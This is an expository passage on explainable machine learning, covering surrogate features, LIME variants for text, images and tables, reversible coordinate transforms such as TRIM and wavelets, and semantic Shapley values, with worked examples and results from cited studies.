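Surrogate features can come from experts in the field, from statistical patterns in the data, or from an encoding that a neural network learns. Experts can name the features, and they know which distinctions matter in practice. In *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge* (2024), 10 of 14 data science practitioners had difficulty with the explanations of AI-suggested features. They trusted features from human colleagues more and found them less complex, although nearly all of them chose some of each.

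Collecting expert knowledge is slow: the work with the screeners took a year. Experts may also group columns in ways that have little to do with how the model uses them. Features that humans choose are not always more useful. Zytek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people classified images from a few patches, and the patches that humans had selected were not necessarily more helpful than those important to a model.

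*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) compared groups of variables defined by experts with groups formed automatically, using 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. A random forest classified each month by whether the unemployment rate had fallen, and the researchers trained decision trees to imitate the forest. Each branching point in a concept tree can test several variables, but only from one group. The expert version used the eight categories in the database's documentation, such as housing, prices and the labour market. The automatic version grouped variables so that every pair in a group had an absolute correlation of at least 0.9.

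A comparison tree without groups shows the problem that grouping was meant to solve. Eight of the nine variables at its top three branching points concerned the labour market, but the reader had to work this out from their names. Two branches also used nearly interchangeable measures of employment, so the choice between them meant little. The expert tree showed "labour market" as the subject of its first branching point, and the automatic tree put the two employment measures in one group.

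Grouping did not clearly reduce fidelity. With up to three tests at each branching point, the trees agreed with the forest on 76 per cent of months with expert groups, 75 per cent with automatic groups and 72 per cent with no groups. With a single test, the order reversed, at 65, 71 and 74 per cent. The standard deviations, 4 to 9 points, are too large to rank the three approaches, and every tree disagreed with the forest on about a quarter of months or more. The evidence that grouping improves readability is weaker still, because it rests only on economists' judgement of the trees, with no user study.

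Automatic grouping needs no expert and shows which variables are interchangeable. But it gives groups labels like "cluster 3", so someone still has to look at the members and think of a name. The method also ignores the sign of a correlation, so a group can contain both a quantity and its opposite, such as employment and unemployment. The group as a whole may then have no "high" or "low".

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, let a neural network learn the features. Their method, ILLUME, describes each case with a small set of new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights differ from case to case. Training keeps cases close together in the new coordinates if their inputs and the model's predictions are similar, and it also encourages similar cases to have similar weights. A single logistic regression on the coordinates then imitates the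 model everywhere. If $x_j$ is input $j$, $W_{rj}(x)$ is its weight in coordinate $z_r$ for this case, and $\beta_r$ is that coordinate's coefficient in the regression, then

$$\sum_r\beta_r z_r=\sum_r\beta_r\sum_j W_{rj}(x)\,x_j=\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_r\beta_r W_{rj}(x)\Bigr)x_j$$

The term in large brackets is the importance score of input $j$. Suppose that for one loan applicant $z_1$ is 0.5 × income + 0.2 × age, $z_2$ is 0.4 × education − 0.1 × age, and the regression uses $2z_1 + z_2$. Income then scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, education 0.4, and age 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. The reader sees only these three scores and doesn't need to interpret $z_1$ or $z_2$. An optional limit on the number of inputs in each coordinate keeps the sums short.

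Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on artificial classifiers whose correct explanations they knew. With four inputs, its scores had a correctness of 0.588, compared with 0.420 for LIME and 0.303 for SHAP. With 64 inputs, ILLUME's correctness fell to 0.077, about the same as that of an ordinary logistic regression on the inputs (0.080). When the prediction of ILLUME's regression doesn't match the model's for a case, ILLUME uses the explanation of the nearest case that has the same model prediction and for which the two do match.

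A learned encoding can follow the model more flexibly than fixed groups can, but its coordinates have no names. ILLUME avoids this problem by translating its explanations back into the inputs, so the inputs must already be readable. For the anonymised card payments, it would return scores for the unreadable inputs V1 to V28. Disentangled encodings aim to make each coordinate control one recognisable property, but someone must still decide what each property is.

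### When the name does not match the measurement

A clear name can still give the wrong idea of what a feature measures. The forest example's "light level" adds up three readings that all describe the summer solstice. An ecologist who took "high" to describe the whole year could be badly wrong about a slope that gets little sun in winter. "Participation" in an online course can mislead in the same way if it depends on hours of video played, because a student can leave a video playing and walk away.

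Readers can misunderstand an accurately named feature if they assume the wrong context. The instructions in the *Pyreal* study explained that each row of the housing data described a whole block, but one participant from the property business took "number of households" to mean households sharing a single home, and another could not see why there were 190 bedrooms. Both were looking at the readable version of the explanation. Experience in the property business probably contributed to the mistake, since estate agents are used to pricing individual houses.

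Showing the formula and the unit of analysis beside the name would let a careful reader catch errors like these. Deliberate concealment is harder to detect. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime and assigns a higher risk to Black people. A developer could include race in a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", and the explanation would then show a score for that concept without mentioning race.

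## Switching recognisable parts of the input on and off

A surrogate feature can be a piece of the case itself, such as a word in a review or a patch of a photograph. It doesn't need an invented name because the reader can see it. LIME uses surrogate features of this kind and represents each perturbation as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per piece. A 1 means that the piece is present, as in the original, and a 0 means that LIME has switched it off, so the original case is all ones. Before running the model, LIME must use an inverse map to turn each altered string back into a real input.

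What "off" means depends on the data:

| Data | Surrogate feature | To switch it off, LIME | Inputs that fit one string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a word | deletes the word | one |
| Image | a patch | paints over the patch | one, for a given fill |
| Table | a range of values, or a category | puts in a value from outside the range or category | many |

In *bLIMEy* ("build LIME yourself"), Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) treated LIME as one of a family of explainers with three parts that a developer can replace: the surrogate features with their maps, the method of drawing perturbations, and the surrogate model. A choice in one part limits the others. Perturbations of text and images have to start as strings of ones and zeros, because random characters or pixels would be meaningless, while perturbations of tables can also start as ordinary rows. If the surrogate model is a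 small decision tree, the explanation consists of conditions that a case meets or fails instead of importance scores.

### Text

A word can be deleted without putting anything in its place, since most text classifiers accept inputs of any length. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, count this as an advantage over images, where a removed part has to be replaced with something. The main difficulty with text is that words affect each other.

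Suppose a model rates how positive a two-word review is. It gives "not good" 0.2, "good" alone 0.9, "not" alone 0.3 and an empty review 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best linear fit is

$$g = 0.625 - 0.45\,z_{\text{not}} + 0.15\,z_{\text{good}}$$

where each $z$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Each coefficient is the average effect of adding the word. Adding "not" changes the prediction by −0.7 when "good" is there and by −0.2 when it isn't, which averages −0.45. Adding "good" changes it by −0.1 and +0.4, which averages +0.15.

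| Words kept | Model | Linear fit | Model minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | 0.2 | 0.325 | −0.125 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.775 | +0.125 |
| not | 0.3 | 0.175 | +0.125 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

The fit is off by 0.125 on every prediction, and no other pair of coefficients gives a smaller total squared error. A linear formula must give "good" the same effect everywhere, but in this model the effect changes sign when "not" is present. The score of +0.15 is therefore misleading for the actual review, where deleting "good" would raise the rating from 0.2 to 0.3. The Shapley values are also −0.45 and +0.15, so switching from LIME to SHAP would not help here.

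LIME's closeness weights can change the sign of the score for "good". If each deleted word multiplies a version's weight by $\varepsilon$, the coefficient of "good" is $-0.1 + 0.5\,\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. This is +0.15 when all versions have equal weight ($\varepsilon = 1$) and negative when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. So "good" can look favourable or unfavourable with the same model and the same four predictions, depending on a setting that the reader never sees.

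One remedy is to let a surrogate feature cover more than one word. Adding a third variable that is 1 only when both words are present makes the fit exact, with coefficients of −0.2 for "not", +0.4 for "good" and −0.5 for the pair. Sokol and Flach likewise suggest using groups of neighbouring words. Anchors, a later method from LIME's creators, replaces the scores with rules. Knab and colleagues give the example of a rule that "not good" indicates negative sentiment. Longer phrases and rules describe interactions better, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the text.

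### Images

For images, the pieces are usually superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. An image classifier can't run on a picture with holes, so LIME has to paint over each patch it switches off. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. LIME's standard software uses the patch's own average colour, which may hide very little.

Sokol and Flach demonstrated this with a photograph to which a neural network gave an 83 per cent probability of showing an Eskimo dog. The probability was still 77 per cent when they filled every patch but one with its average colour, but it dropped to 9 per cent when they used black. Average colours turn the photograph into a coarse mosaic in which the dog remains recognisable, so the patches that show the dog can score far too low.

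They then covered increasing numbers of patches in 100 photographs, using eight kinds of fill. Average colours disturbed the predictions least, while black, white, four other fixed colours and random colours all had similar effects. The difference between average colours and the other fills grew as the number of patches per photograph rose from 5 to 40, because a small patch is nearly uniform and filling it with its average colour barely changes it. A fixed colour is therefore safer, but using one relies on the model not associating that colour with any class, and it leaves visible edges around the covered patches.

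All these fills also produce images unlike any photograph in the training data. The prediction for a photo of a dog with patches blacked out may reveal more about how the network handles damaged images than about why it recognised the dog in the original.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe a photograph of a sticking plaster for which none of eight colour fills made the plaster the most important patch. Colour fills fail when the fill resembles the original patch, or when the patch's outline reveals what was there. Their method, LILI, uses a second neural network to paint in plausible scenery. This worked for the plaster, but superpixels often leave a thin rim of an object outside the patch, and in a picture of three rose hips the second network used the rim to paint the fruit back in. LILI therefore enlarges each patch by a few pixels before filling it.

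Photographs altered with the new fills were much closer to real ones in an image network's internal features. The measured distance was 6.7 for LILI and 30.5 for average-colour fills. The explanations improved less. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 images to their highest-scoring regions and scored how well the classifier still recognised them, favouring smaller crops. LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting and LIME −1.63, where lower is better, but the middle half of each method's scores spanned more than one point. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.4 for LIME, and its repeated runs agreed slightly less.

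Realistic filling also changes what a score measures. The score compares the plaster with whatever the second network puts in its place, which can depend on which other patches are off. An error by the second network can therefore be mistaken for a property of the classifier.

How the image is cut also matters. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of cutting, sampling and scoring on three networks and 1,000 photographs. They hid each photograph's pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. If the explanation is good, the prediction stays high in the first case and falls sharply in the second, so they used the difference to measure quality.

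Four scoring formulas, including LIME's and SHAP's, averaged between 14.6 and 15.8 per cent with a square grid and between 17.1 and 18.0 per cent with superpixels. The number of perturbations had a larger effect. LIME's formula averaged 6.8 per cent with 50 randomly chosen perturbations and 25.8 per cent with several thousand. Fifty is very few, since a linear model of 49 patches has 50 coefficients to estimate, counting the constant.

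Superpixels suit photographs, but they did worse than other cuts on scanned documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel programs, SLIC and Quickshift, with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing. Agreement is the average rank correlation between repeated runs, and fit is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate model reproduces:

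| Way of cutting the page | Agreement | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Part of the advantage comes from having fewer pieces. Agreement fell as the number of pieces rose, and text boxes combined with a fine grid were less stable than SLIC. Even with the text boxes, a fit of 0.56 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

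The text boxes did reveal a fault that superpixels tended to hide. Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that differs by document type, and earlier researchers had found that networks often relied on the code rather than the rest of the page. In 15 of the 60 pages that Telnoff and colleagues checked, the code's text box had the highest score. On those 15 pages, SLIC ranked the code among its top five patches only five times. On the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, because SLIC tended to merge the small code with the blank paper around it. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, since Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages by the text-box result, but someone who used only SLIC would probably still have missed the problem on most of them.

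Readers can treat a low fit as a warning that the explanation may be unfaithful, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that explanations should come with an estimate of their faithfulness. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for networks that model judgements of whether images are authentic. It measures the surrogate model's fit for each image and interprets the LIME scores accordingly.

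It is harder to tell which of the many proposed repairs works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the LIME variants in their survey, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME.

### Tables

Even when the columns in a table are already readable, LIME converts them into features that can be switched on and off. By default it divides each numerical column into four ranges, or bins, that each hold a quarter of the data. If an applicant is 34 and the nearest boundaries are 28 and 41, the surrogate feature is "age between 28 and 41", which is 1 for any age in that range and 0 for any other.

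The string no longer determines the input, because a 0 for age could mean 19 or 70, and even a 1 could mean 29 or 40. LIME picks a range at random and then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the range's boundaries. Sokol and colleagues identified this step as a source of the instability that earlier researchers had noticed in LIME's explanations but hadn't traced to a cause. LIME also draws each column separately, which destroys any correlation between columns, so a table of children's measurements could yield a two-year-old who weighs 60 kilograms.

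Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what the scores measure. They analysed LIME's standard software for numerical columns, without its optional selection of features. Let $d$ be the number of features and $p$ the number of ranges per feature. A perturbation with $k$ features outside the original case's ranges has the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width. As the number of perturbations grows, the scores settle on fixed values, for which Garreau and von Luxburg give an exact formula. For a large width it simplifies to

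$$\beta_j=\frac{p}{p-1}\Bigl(\mathrm{E}[f\mid j\text{ in range}]-\mathrm{E}[f]\Bigr)=\mathrm{E}[f\mid j\text{ in range}]-\mathrm{E}[f\mid j\text{ out of range}]$$

where $\beta_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and "in range" means in the same range as the original case. The score is the model's average prediction when the feature is in that range, minus its average prediction when the feature is in any other. The averages run over all values of the other features.

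The explanation is less local than LIME's name suggests. The default width is $\sqrt{0.75d}$, so a perturbation that shares none of the case's ranges has a weight of $\exp(-2/3)$, or about 0.51, which is roughly half the weight of one that shares them all.

If a model does not use a feature, that feature's score is zero apart from random noise, whatever the width and however complicated the rest of the model is. The proof depends on LIME drawing each feature separately. Whether an unused feature falls in its range is then unrelated to the values of the other features, so the average prediction is the same either way. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the result with a model of wine quality that did not use its last six inputs. Drawing features separately creates impossible rows, but it also keeps correlation with a used feature from giving an unused feature a nonzero score.

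**Linear models.** If the model multiplies feature $j$ by a coefficient $\lambda_j$, the score is

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\,\bigl(m_{\text{in}}-\bar m_{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the average value LIME draws from the case's own range and $\bar m_{\text{out}}$ is the mean of the corresponding averages for the other ranges. The score is proportional to the coefficient, as one would hope, but the number of ranges can erase it.

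Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10, has a coefficient of 3, and has a value of 1 in the case being explained. Splitting the feature into four ranges gives midpoints of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The case falls in the third range, and the other three midpoints average about −0.83, so the score is 3 × (2.5 + 0.83) = 10. Splitting it into five ranges gives midpoints of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The case then falls in the middle range, and the other midpoints average zero, so the score is 3 × 0 = 0. SHAP would give 3 with either split. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg brought every score close to zero by changing four ranges to five.

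Cases in the same ranges always get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. Explanations can also differ considerably between nearly identical cases on either side of a boundary. The width can change the sign of a score, as it did for one feature of a wine-quality model. A feature can also score highly where the model's output is constant. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a decision tree whose output was high only in one small region. Cases far from that region still got a large score for the first feature if they fell in the same range of that feature as the region, because the average includes perturbations that land in the region.

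For tables, Sokol and colleagues recommend reversing the order of the steps. The explainer first draws complete rows near the case and runs the model on them, then converts the rows to ones and zeros. This requires the forward map but not the inverse map, so it removes the random step. The rows must be close to the case, and their predictions must differ clearly, or the surrogate model has nothing to learn from.

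Sokol and Flach also propose choosing the ranges with a decision tree, which places boundaries where the model's predictions change. They tested this on four public datasets by measuring how uniform the outcomes were within each region. On housing data, a tree with 80 regions did better than quartile ranges, which split the same data into 441. On diabetes data, the tree needed 224 regions, compared with 428 for the quartiles. The test used the true outcomes in the data instead of a model's predictions, so it supports this way of choosing ranges but does not measure the fidelity of any explanation. Boundaries chosen this way may also mean less to the reader than familiar ones such as age groups.

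### Behaviour that on and off cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Better patches and fills would not help LIME explain this model. If LIME covers the sky, the remaining patches are still sepia and the model may still label the picture "retro", so the sky scores about zero, as does every other patch. If the model instead responds to the share of the picture that is sepia, each patch scores roughly in proportion to its size. Both sets of scores correctly report the effect of covering patches, but a reader could not learn from either that the model responds to tone.

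A developer who suspected that the photograph's tone affected the prediction could add a switch for it, with an inverse map that turns the photograph plain black and white. But someone has to think of the right switch in advance. Similarly, switches that delete words can't test the effect of word order, because deleting words from "dog bites man" never produces "man bites dog". A switch also can't show how the prediction would change if a face looked slightly older. That requires surrogate features that vary continuously.

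## Explaining the model in new coordinates that can be reversed

Income, the loudness of a musical note and the apparent age of a face can all rise or fall gradually. An explanation can score such quantities directly if a program can turn any new value back into raw inputs. Write the forward map as $T$, so that a case $x$ has the surrogate features $s=T(x)$, and suppose for now that $T$ has an exact inverse map $T^{-1}$. The importance method then explains the composed function

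$$f'(s)=f\bigl(T^{-1}(s)\bigr)$$

which converts surrogate features into raw inputs and runs the original model on them. Because $T^{-1}(T(x))=x$, the composed function gives every case the same prediction as the model. Its inputs are the surrogate features, so LIME, SHAP or any other importance method applied to $f'$ will score those.

Nobody has to retrain or alter the model. *Explanation Space* (2024) uses this construction to explain classifiers of time series. *CENDRe* (2026) builds it into neural networks with a "virtual inspection layer", an extra step at the network's input that applies $T$ and immediately reverses it. The network still receives its usual inputs, while the importance method scores the surrogate features that $T$ produces.

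For the loan model, the composed function is $3u-2v$. Suppose an importance method changes the debt from 2 to 1 for the applicant whose income is 1. The inverse map gives $x_1=\sqrt2$ and $x_2=0$, and the model's output changes from −1 to 1. Both raw inputs change together, as they would for a real applicant, so the method gives the correct scores of +3 for income and −4 for debt.

### Converting scores and converting gradients

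It might seem simpler to score the raw inputs first and apply the forward map to the scores. The loan applicant's scores were +1.5 for $x_1$ and −2.5 for $x_2$, so this shortcut gives

$$\text{income: }\frac{1.5+(-2.5)}{\sqrt2}\approx-0.71\qquad\text{debt: }\frac{1.5-(-2.5)}{\sqrt2}\approx+2.83$$

Both signs are wrong, and the total is 2.12, while the model's output is −1. Each score here is a coefficient times a value. The forward map converts the values correctly, but the coefficients need a different conversion, so applying the forward map to the product converts neither correctly.

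No rule can always convert finished scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ into scores for income and debt, because those scores can lack the necessary information. Suppose an applicant's income and debt are both 1, so that $x_1=\sqrt2$ and $x_2=0$. The loan model's scores are +1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and a different model, $f=x_1/\sqrt2$, gives the same two scores. In terms of income and debt, however, the loan model's scores are +3 and −2, while the other model's are +0.5 and +0.5. A rule that uses only the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ would have to give the same answer for both models. Those scores don't reflect the coefficient of $x_2$, because this applicant's value of $x_2$ is zero.

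Gradients do convert. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes, and the chain rule of calculus gives it in the new coordinates:

$$\frac{\partial f'}{\partial s_j}=\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial s_j}$$

The second factor describes how the inverse map moves each raw input when surrogate feature $j$ changes. In the loan model, raising income by one unit raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $1/\sqrt2$, so the gradient for income is $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}+\tfrac{5}{\sqrt2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}=3$. Raising debt by one unit raises $x_1$ but lowers $x_2$ by the same amount, so the gradient for debt is $\tfrac12-\tfrac52=-2$. Multiplying these gradients by the applicant's income and debt gives the correct scores, but the gradients must be converted before this multiplication.

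### Scoring one part of the new coordinates

Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, introduced a general version of this construction called TRIM. They add a mask $M$, a list of numbers (usually ones and zeros) that selects which surrogate features to score:

$$\mathrm{TRIM}(s)=\mathrm{attr}(f';\,s),\qquad s=M\odot T(x)$$

Here attr is any importance method that explains single predictions, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If $T$ is the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, the mask can keep one band of frequencies and set the rest to zero. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail, so the score measures the importance of all structure of a certain size, wherever it lies in the image.

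Singh and colleagues mostly used TRIM with contextual decomposition, which tracks the selected part of the input through a neural network. At each layer it splits every activation into $\beta$, the contribution of the selected part, and $\gamma$, everything else. Where the network multiplies by weights, the method multiplies both parts by the same weights and splits the layer's constant term between them. Where the network replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies that step to $\beta$ alone, then subtracts the result from the network's actual activation after the step to get $\gamma$. The final $\beta$ is the score. The rest of the image stays in the calculation, so the method does not need to run the network on a filtered image alone.

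Their main example comes from cosmology. Matter bends light, so astronomers can map the mass between Earth and distant galaxies from small distortions in the galaxies' shapes. Singh and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 simulated mass maps, from ten simulated universes, to predict how much matter each universe contained. On 10,000 test maps, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.92$). Cosmologists reason about the sizes of structures rather than pixels, and they need to know whether such a network has learned physics or flaws in the simulations.

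The scores peaked at an angular frequency of about 10,000, roughly the scale of galaxy clusters, and fell at higher frequencies. This makes physical sense because clusters are very sensitive to the amount of matter, while chance variation between maps dominates the larger structures and the simulations blur the smaller ones. The agreement is reassuring, but a simulation flaw at the scale of clusters would produce the same peak.

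A simulation with a known answer gives firmer evidence. Singh and colleagues generated 500 datasets of random numbers, picked a frequency at random for each, and labelled every row by whether that frequency's strength was above its median. They trained a small network on the labels and checked whether each importance method ranked the chosen frequency first. Contextual decomposition failed 0.4 per cent of the time, DeepLIFT 3.6 per cent, SHAP 4.0 per cent and integrated gradients 4.2 per cent. The Fourier transform can be reversed exactly, so these errors come from the importance methods or from networks that learned the rule imperfectly, not from the change of coordinates.

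Many readable descriptions do not fully determine the input. Singh and colleagues applied TRIM to a fake-news classifier with 94.8 per cent accuracy, replacing its word counts with a short list of topics. The topic that counted most towards "fake" included the words "clinton" and "emails". But a list of topics cannot reproduce an article's exact words, so the inverse map returns something different from the classifier's original input.

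The remedy is to keep the residual, $r=x-T^{-1}(T(x))$, and add it back before running the model, so the composed function is $f(T^{-1}(s)+r)$. Suppose the only surrogate feature is a photograph's average brightness. The inverse map alone returns a plain grey rectangle. Adding the residual restores the photograph, and raising the surrogate feature by ten then brightens every pixel by ten. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021) point out in a later chapter, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, that leaving out the residual can make a gradient method evaluate the model on inputs unlike any it was trained for. However, the residual gets no score, so if the model relies on something that only the residual contains, its effect stays in the baseline and does not appear in the explanation.

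The 2021 chapter also uses TRIM to choose the coordinates, which are wavelets, short ripples that each have a position and a size. Training adjusts their shape so that they can rebuild the data exactly while only a few of them get large TRIM scores. On a cell biology problem, a linear model using the largest wavelet coefficients had an $R^2$ about 10 per cent higher than the 0.237 of the neural network it learned from. The best $R^2$ was 0.231 without the TRIM term and 0.197 with standard wavelets, so the importance scores helped to find useful coordinates.

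### Heartbeats, brain waves and sounds

Time series suit this approach well, because engineers already have reversible ways to rewrite them. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, adapted integrated gradients to any coordinates with a differentiable inverse map. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline to the case, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled. In surrogate features the formula is

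$$\phi_j=(s_j-\hat s_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f'}{\partial s_j}\bigl(\hat s+t(s-\hat s)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $\hat s$ is the baseline in the new coordinates and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline. Fourier coefficients are complex numbers, for which the ordinary formula does not work, so Kechris and colleagues derived a version that keeps this property.

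One example is a network that estimates heart rate from a wristband's optical sensor. A steady pulse produces a wave in the signal at the heart's frequency and a weaker one at twice that frequency, while arm movement adds others. In one recording, the network's estimate was within one beat per minute of the true rate, and the two heart frequencies had the highest scores. In another, the estimate was off by almost 27 beats, and frequencies unrelated to the heart had higher scores than the heart's. A doctor could tell from these scores that the second reading was unreliable, but not from scores for individual moments in the recording.

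Deleting the highest-scoring 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the same share of top-scoring time points changed it by 10. This difference overstates the advantage of the new coordinates, because a frequency spans the whole recording and a time point covers only an instant. A comparison within the same coordinates is fairer. For a network that detects epileptic seizures from electrodes on the scalp, Kechris and colleagues separated the recording into independent sources, such as seizure activity and muscle noise. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a source chosen at random.

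Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use the chain rule to score wavelets, which show both where something mattered and how fine the relevant detail was. They added features back to blank inputs in order of importance and recorded the probability the model gave the correct class. On 1,000 photographs, this averaged 0.447 with wavelet scores and 0.364 with the best of four standard heatmap methods. In the reverse test, which removes the most important features first, a lower number is better. Wavelet scores did better on photographs, at 0.049 against 0.113, but worse on sound recordings, at 0.260 against 0.047.

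Kechris and colleagues found that no single set of coordinates was best for every dataset they tried. They also warn that a badly chosen set can produce explanations that look clean but mislead, because every reversible map yields scores that add up correctly. Scores for the loan model's own inputs would add up too, since those inputs are a reversible rewriting of income and debt.

### Splicing two cases together

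De Mijolla and colleagues applied the same idea to Shapley values, calling the results semantic Shapley values. Where ordinary SHAP would mix the pixels of two photographs, they mix the surrogate features:

$$v(S)=\mathrm{E}_{x'}\Bigl[f\Bigl(T^{-1}\bigl(s_S(x),\,s_{\bar S}(x')\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

$x$ is the case to explain and $x'$ is another case from the data. The method computes surrogate features for both, takes those in the group $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $x'$, turns the combined list back into raw inputs and runs the model. It repeats this with many different $x'$ and averages the outputs to get $v(S)$. The ordinary Shapley formula then turns the values $v(S)$ into scores.

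Suppose the other loan applicant has an income of −1 and a debt of 1. To find the value of knowing only the first applicant's income, the method combines that income, which is 1, with the other applicant's debt. The inverse map gives $x_1=\sqrt2$ and $x_2=0$, and the model's output is 1. Averaging over applicants with every combination of income and debt recovers the scores of +3 and −4.

The first experiments used the Fourier transform and two classifiers of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One, the robust classifier, had been trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for people to notice that make a model give a wrong answer. The other, the ordinary classifier, had not. In a photograph of a horse, the ordinary classifier responded to high frequencies, while the robust one relied almost entirely on low ones. De Mijolla and colleagues then altered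 the photograph to fool each classifier, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. The robust classifier still answered "horse", but the ordinary one changed its answer to "ship", and according to the scores, the mistake came from high frequencies.

The same pattern held when they averaged the scores over the whole dataset and when they used larger photographs, for which they grouped the frequencies into 25 bands to keep the calculation manageable. Using wavelets, Kasmi and colleagues similarly found that three kinds of robust training all made a network rely more on coarser detail. In the photographs of banded and woven surfaces, where pixel scores had left the role of texture unclear, the frequency scores had sharp peaks that matched the repeating patterns.

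Frequencies still do not describe a face or an object in ordinary terms. To get such a description, de Mijolla and colleagues used neural networks as the maps. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. If training has disentangled the encoding, so that each number controls one property, the encoder can serve as the forward map and the decoder as an approximate inverse.

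A test of this approach used dSprites, a set of artificial images that vary only in the shape, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position of a white figure. The model was a simple rule that sorted images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half. The correct explanation is therefore known to be that vertical position and size matter, while the other three properties hardly do. The average importance scores matched this. In one image, a large figure was in the bottom half, so the top half had no white pixels and the model chose the lowest class. Vertical position got most of the credit for this prediction, and size got a negative score because a large figure would usually belong to a higher class.

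The encoding's two numbers for position each mixed the horizontal and vertical directions, so de Mijolla and colleagues rotated them to line up with those directions. They could do this because they knew what the properties were, which is rarely the case with real photographs.

The facial-attractiveness classifier agreed with the dataset's labels 78.7 per cent of the time. To explain it, de Mijolla and colleagues used an existing image-editing network that could change labelled attributes such as gender, age, hair colour and glasses. Across the dataset, gender had the largest score, and age, glasses and blond hair also mattered. Women in this dataset are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled "attractive", so the classifier had probably learned that bias. For one young man it classified as unattractive, being male contributed to that result, while being young counted against it.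 Pixel scores had not shown the influence of these attributes.

As a check, De Mijolla and colleagues explained a second classifier, which recognised slightly open mouths with 91.8 per cent accuracy. The scores went mainly to the attribute "mouth slightly open", as they should. For the attractiveness classifier, changing the attribute "young" made almost no visible difference to the man's photograph but shifted the prediction considerably. They ran the classifier on a series of edited photographs and concluded that it did use this feature. The test shows that the classifier responds to the edits, but not whether it responds to signs of youth or to a faint trace that the editing network leaves in the pixels.

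### When the inverse map is a neural network

A learned decoder seldom reconstructs an image exactly. If $\tilde x$ is the rebuilt version of $x$, then $v(S)$ with every feature present is $f(\tilde x)$, not $f(x)$. The scores therefore add up to the model's output for the rebuilt image, minus the average output for other rebuilt images. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 and its rebuilt version 0.7, the scores don't account for the difference of 0.2, and a reader can't detect this gap from the scores alone.

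Running the classifier on both the original and the rebuilt input measures how much rebuilding changes its output. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with a diffusion model (a network that generates images by gradually removing noise), reports that rebuilding an image hardly changed a classifier's outputs, although the rebuilt images lost small printed text. Explaining a classifier that relies on such text, as some document classifiers rely on printed codes, would require a decoder that can reproduce it.

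A residual can restore lost detail when the edits are small, but after a large edit the old detail may no longer fit. If the edit turns a head, the original skin texture lands in the wrong place. *DiffEx* (2025), a method for microscope images of cells, instead gives the decoder two codes, one for meaningful properties and one for the remaining detail. It can then change the first code and keep the second.

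Entangled features cause more serious errors, because the explanation credits the wrong features. De Mijolla and colleagues found this when explaining a rule that detected whether a handwritten digit contained a closed hole. The scores were mostly sensible. Digit identity mattered most, since a 0 or an 8 nearly always has a hole and a 1 nearly never does. But the feature for stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole, and the feature for writing style could turn a 7 into a 9, so some of the credit for the hole went to thickness and style. *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion* (2026) separates this kind of fault from lost detail by training classifiers on encodings and on the images rebuilt from them. If the classifier trained on encodings does worse, the encodings must still contain the information, since the decoder could recover it, but in a form that is harder for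 a classifier to use.

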